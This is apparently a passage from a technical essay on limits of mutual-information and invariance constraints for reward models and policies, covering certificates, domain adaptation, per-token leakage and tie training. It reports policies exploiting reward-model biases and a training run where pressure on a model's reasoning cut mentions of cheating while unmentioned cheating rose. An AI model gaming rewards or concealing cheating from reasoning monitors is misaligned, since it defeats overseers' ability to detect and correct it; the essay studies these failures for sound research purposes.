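Worst-case limits such as local differential privacy can therefore remain effective when answers are selected by score. With ε = 0.2 and equally common long and short answers, an answer with any given score has at most a 55% chance of being long, so selecting by score can't make more than 55% of the chosen answers long. The limit has to hold separately for each prompt, because selection compares answers to the same prompt. It also applies only to selection among the original policy's answers. A policy trained on the scores can learn what triggers a bonus and write kinds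 of answer that the original policy never produced.

A certificate for the score can't rule out small differences, and selecting the highest-scoring answer can amplify them. With 10,000 long and 10,000 short answers and no measured difference, a developer can certify that the shares of long and short answers above any score threshold differ by at most about 3 percentage points. It would still be possible for 3% of long answers to outscore all other answers, and the best of 100 would then be long 89% of the time.

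#### Measuring again after training

The developer can freeze the trained policy, collect new answers and calculate a new certificate. Repeating this widens the margin only slightly. With 10,000 fresh answers in each group, the margin for a single yes-or-no decision is 1.9 points, and it rises to 2.6 points if 20 successive certificates must all hold with 95% confidence.

But the new measurement can be misleading if the policy has already exploited the bias. Mutual information between score and length cannot exceed the entropy of length. If 99.9% of the policy's answers are now long, that entropy is only 0.008 nats, so the mutual information is tiny even if length can still be determined exactly from the score. A sample of 10,000 answers would include only about ten short ones. The developer would have to generate short answers some other way, and the certificate would then apply to that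 artificial mixture.

### When the inputs change

Inputs can also change without any optimisation. Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE, their decision-tree method, on Californian census data from 2015 and evaluated it on data from 2016. They report "some degradation" and leave the problem to later work. In a separate test, they removed up to 10% of the feature values, filled the gaps with typical values and recalculated the certificate. A producer with enough labelled data from the new distribution can also recalculate the certificate, but the original certificate does not cover that distribution.

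Domain adaptation is the problem of training a classifier to work on data from two sources when only one source is labelled. The unlabelled source is called the target. One approach trains a representation that hides which source an input came from. This is an invariance constraint in which S is the input's source.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show that a perfect constraint can make the classifier fail completely. In their example, each input is a number:

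| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, spread evenly | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Label is 1 when the input is | Above −0.5 | Below 1.5 |
| Encoder | Adds 1 | Subtracts 1 |
| Representation | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Label is 1 when the representation is | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |

Before encoding, the rule "1 if the number is between −0.5 and 1.5" is correct for every input. After encoding, the representation is independent of whether an input came from the source or the target, but the same encoded value has opposite correct labels in each. Any classifier's error rates on the source and target therefore sum to 1, so a classifier that makes no errors on the source gets every target input wrong.

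A simpler encoder can fail in the same way. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) considers points in a square, with source points in the upper-left and lower-right quarters and target points in the other two. Suppose the label is 1 for points in the right half. In the source, those are exactly the points in the lower half, so a model that keeps only the vertical coordinate makes no errors there. The vertical coordinate also has the same distribution in the source and target, but the model is wrong on every target point. The paper concludes that adaptation is impossible without overlap between the two distributions or some further assumption.

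Zhao and colleagues prove what would be enough for success:

target error ≤ source error + distance between the distributions + disagreement between the labelling rules

Training can reduce the first two terms using labelled source data and unlabelled target data, but measuring the third requires target labels. If the target consists of a newly trained policy's answers, the developer needs new human judgements to check whether the old scores still track quality.

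Their other theorem gives a lower bound on the sum of the two error rates when the proportions of positive labels differ. Suppose 50% of answers are good before policy training and 80% are good afterwards, and the representation hides which period an answer came from. The theorem implies that the sum is at least 0.037. The simpler argument from Zhao and Gordon's work on fairness gives a much stronger bound of 0.30. A model that can't distinguish the periods has to label the same share of answers as good in both, so its predictions don't reflect the improvement.

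Zhao and colleagues also trained digit classifiers with gradient reversal on four pairs of image collections. Accuracy on the target rose within about ten iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the source kept rising. The theorem would predict this decline because the collections had different proportions of each digit, although overfitting to the source could produce a similar one. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that combine invariance with low source error "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ.

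Reward models that compress everything have the same weakness. InfoRM's penalty, as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) defines it, is the same kind of bound as FRG's, but it is averaged over the preference dataset, and a policy may learn to write answers whose divergence is much higher than that average. Developers can at least recalculate the penalty for the new answers. Li and colleagues found that answers became shorter after they trained a chatbot with DIR, but a drop in length doesn't show how strongly the new answers' scores depend on length.

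### Limiting what a policy uses

Developers could instead put the constraint on the policy itself. Let A be the policy's action, S the feature it should ignore, and C everything else it sees. The objective becomes

maximise average reward − β · I(A;S|C)

In *InfoBot*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) applied this penalty to agents that navigate simulated rooms. S is the agent's goal, such as the location it has to reach. The penalty is the average divergence between the agent's behaviour when it knows the goal and its default behaviour, which is its behaviour averaged over all goals.

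Goyal and colleagues calculate the penalty by passing the goal through an encoder that adds a known amount of noise. As in FRG, they then measure the output's divergence from a fixed normal distribution. Their penalty is therefore a true upper bound on average, unlike CLUB with a learned network.

The penalty was meant to help agents cope with new mazes, and it did. Agents trained with it on two-room mazes solved almost all mazes with ten small rooms, while ordinary agents solved fewer than half. But the penalty was meant to limit agents' use of the goal, not eliminate it. They learned to follow habits that suit any goal and to consult the goal only at "decision states", such as the junction of a T-shaped maze.

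An agent can be designed to leak information about its goal only rarely. Suppose it walks down a corridor for 99 steps and then turns left or right, depending on which of two equally likely goals it has. Over the 100 steps, its actions reveal an average of 0.0069 nats per step about the goal, but the final turn reveals the goal completely.

#### Hiding a goal from an observer

*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) used the same penalty for a purpose closer to assurance. One agent, Alice, knows the goal, and a competitor, Bob, tries to infer it by watching her. Penalising the information about the goal in Alice's actions reduced Bob's success in a simple game, even though she had trained without him.

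When Bob sees only Alice's position, Strouse and colleagues penalise the information her state reveals about the goal. They note that if this information is zero, Bob can't guess the goal better than chance from her states, which is true for a single state but not for a sequence. Suppose Alice visits room 1 and then room 2 for one goal, and room 2 and then room 1 for the other. She visits each room equally often under both goals, so the penalty is zero, but anyone who watches the whole route knows the goal.

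#### Why small leaks add up

For a language model, each action is a token, a word or part of a word. The chain rule for mutual information gives the total for an answer of T tokens:

I(A₁,…,A_T; S | C) = Σ_t I(A_t; S | C, A₁,…,A_(t−1))

Each term is the information about S that one token adds to the earlier ones. With a limit of 0.001 nats per token, the bound on the total is 0.7 nats after 700 tokens. A binary feature carries at most ln 2 (about 0.693) nats, so a 700-token answer could reveal S completely while staying within the limit.

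Small hints about S add up across tokens, even when they partly repeat one another. Suppose each token independently matches S with a probability of 52.2%, and so carries 0.001 nats of information about S. A majority vote over 700 tokens then identifies S about 88% of the time, so a reader could use the vote to make decisions with a parity gap of 0.76. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.14 between equally common groups requires limiting the whole answer to 0.01 nats, or 0.000014 nats per token. The per-token limit is even lower for longer answers.

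Recent methods for language models average over tokens. *IIB-LPO* (2026) starts from an objective that limits the information a model's reasoning retains about the prompt while preserving information about the answer. In practice, it multiplies the model's uncertainty about each next token by an estimate of how much the choice of that token improves the result, then averages over all tokens to get a score. Doubling the length of the reasoning can therefore double the total information without changing the score.

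*Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) also uses token-level uncertainty, because calculating the exact objective would require generating extra answers. Both methods are designed to improve reasoning, and neither specifies a feature for the model to ignore.

Limiting the total information used over a whole episode avoids the problem with averages. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) does this by penalising an agent only for information it couldn't have predicted from its previous step. Its agents earned up to five times as much reward as agents that used the same number of bits with an ordinary bottleneck.

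However, the limit that Eysenbach and colleagues place on information covers everything the agent observes. If it were low enough to hide a particular feature from readers of a chatbot's answer, the chatbot could barely respond to the question. The limit also gives less weight to later steps. They also point out that an agent can use less information by changing its behaviour. A self-driving car might stop overtaking and leave more distance to the car ahead, so it has less to observe. This may be good driving, but it changes the distribution on which the information would be measured.

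A strict limit on the whole text can also forbid good answers. If S is the user's stated opinion, an answer that quotes the opinion to correct it reveals S. Developers who want to prevent flattery need to constrain the answer's verdict instead. They can also certify a verdict by counting if it has only a few possible values. No distribution-free method can certify the full text, because long answers almost never repeat.

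### Features without labels

All these constraints require someone to name the feature and label it in the data. A score that is independent of length can still depend on any feature nobody measured, including one that is strongly correlated with length.

Suppose half of all answers are long, and 90% of long answers but only 10% of short ones contain a list. A model approves 10% of the long answers and 10% of the short ones, choosing only answers with lists. Its decisions have zero mutual information with length, but it approves 20% of answers with lists and none without. If lists were unrelated to length, it could approve every answer with a list and reject all the others, still with zero mutual information. Training a policy on such decisions would encourage it to write lists.

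Google has reported a parallel case in which training reduced the visible sign of a behaviour but not the behaviour itself. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a run in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the amount of cheating, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled.

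In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. This evidence is from a small run that was not part of any production model. The pressure acted on what the model wrote, not on a measure of mutual information, so the run did not test an invariance constraint. But an encoder trained against a weak adversary can likewise satisfy the measurement while retaining the information the developer wanted to remove.

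### Changing the data instead

Tie training tries to reduce reliance on unwanted features without naming them. Developers collect pairs of equally good answers and add them to the preference data, either with random labels or with each answer marked as the winner once. If the model's scores for the two answers differ by m, the loss for a pair labelled both ways is

ln(1 + e^(−m)) + ln(1 + e^m)

This loss is smallest when m = 0, where it is 1.39, and it rises to 2.25 when m = 2. Since the two answers are equally good, a reward for quality adds nothing to m, but a reward for length does if their lengths differ. Training therefore reduces the reward for length and for any other irrelevant feature that varies within the pairs. The model can still give higher scores to long answers when they are better, which a constraint on marginal independence would not allow.

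More ordinary preference data may not help because, according to the supporting theory, training leaves some weight on features that merely correlate with quality, even with unlimited data and no wrong labels. The proof assumes that the model's score is a weighted sum of features and that training changes the weights only slightly. A similar proof, with a further assumption about stability, shows that ties shrink these weights.

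Researchers tested this on the small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to choose between two hotels. Price, star rating, amenities and distance from a convention centre determined which hotel was better. During training, irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size correlated at 0.99 with the hotels' true value. The researchers then tested the model with that correlation kept, removed or reversed.

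| Training data | Accuracy, correlation kept | Accuracy, correlation removed | Accuracy, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The two kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so quantity alone can't explain why the second kind worked better on the reversed test. In a separate experiment with a simpler neural network, increasing the ordinary data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs left accuracy on a reversed test at about 25%. With 32,000 pairs, making ties 25% of the training set raised that accuracy to about 70%.

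These results directly measure behaviour under changed correlations, which mutual-information penalties do not address. But the tests used artificial data with known values. In the hotel test, accuracy still fell when the correlation changed, so the irrelevant details probably kept some influence. Ties also can't remove the influence of a feature that never varies within a tie.

Ties also depend on the judge. Suppose annotators unconsciously give long answers an extra half point. When they call a long and a short answer equal, the long one is really half a point worse, and training on that tie teaches the model to give long answers the same extra half point.

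Counterfactual pairs are more targeted. A developer edits one feature of an answer, such as its formatting, and trains the model to give both versions the same score. This works only for features that someone can name and change separately, which is rarely possible for length. The developer can instead choose pairs in which the better answer has less of the unwanted feature, but too many of these can teach the model to penalise the feature. Training for equal scores avoids this problem because the loss is smallest when the feature has no influence.

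Edited pairs also make testing easier because the developer can count how often an edit changes the score by more than some tolerance. If no edit does so in 1,000 fresh pairs, the true rate is at most 0.37% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a best-of-100 search would include at least one affected answer 31% of the time. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 37,000 pairs without a failure, all drawn from answers by the policy used in the search.
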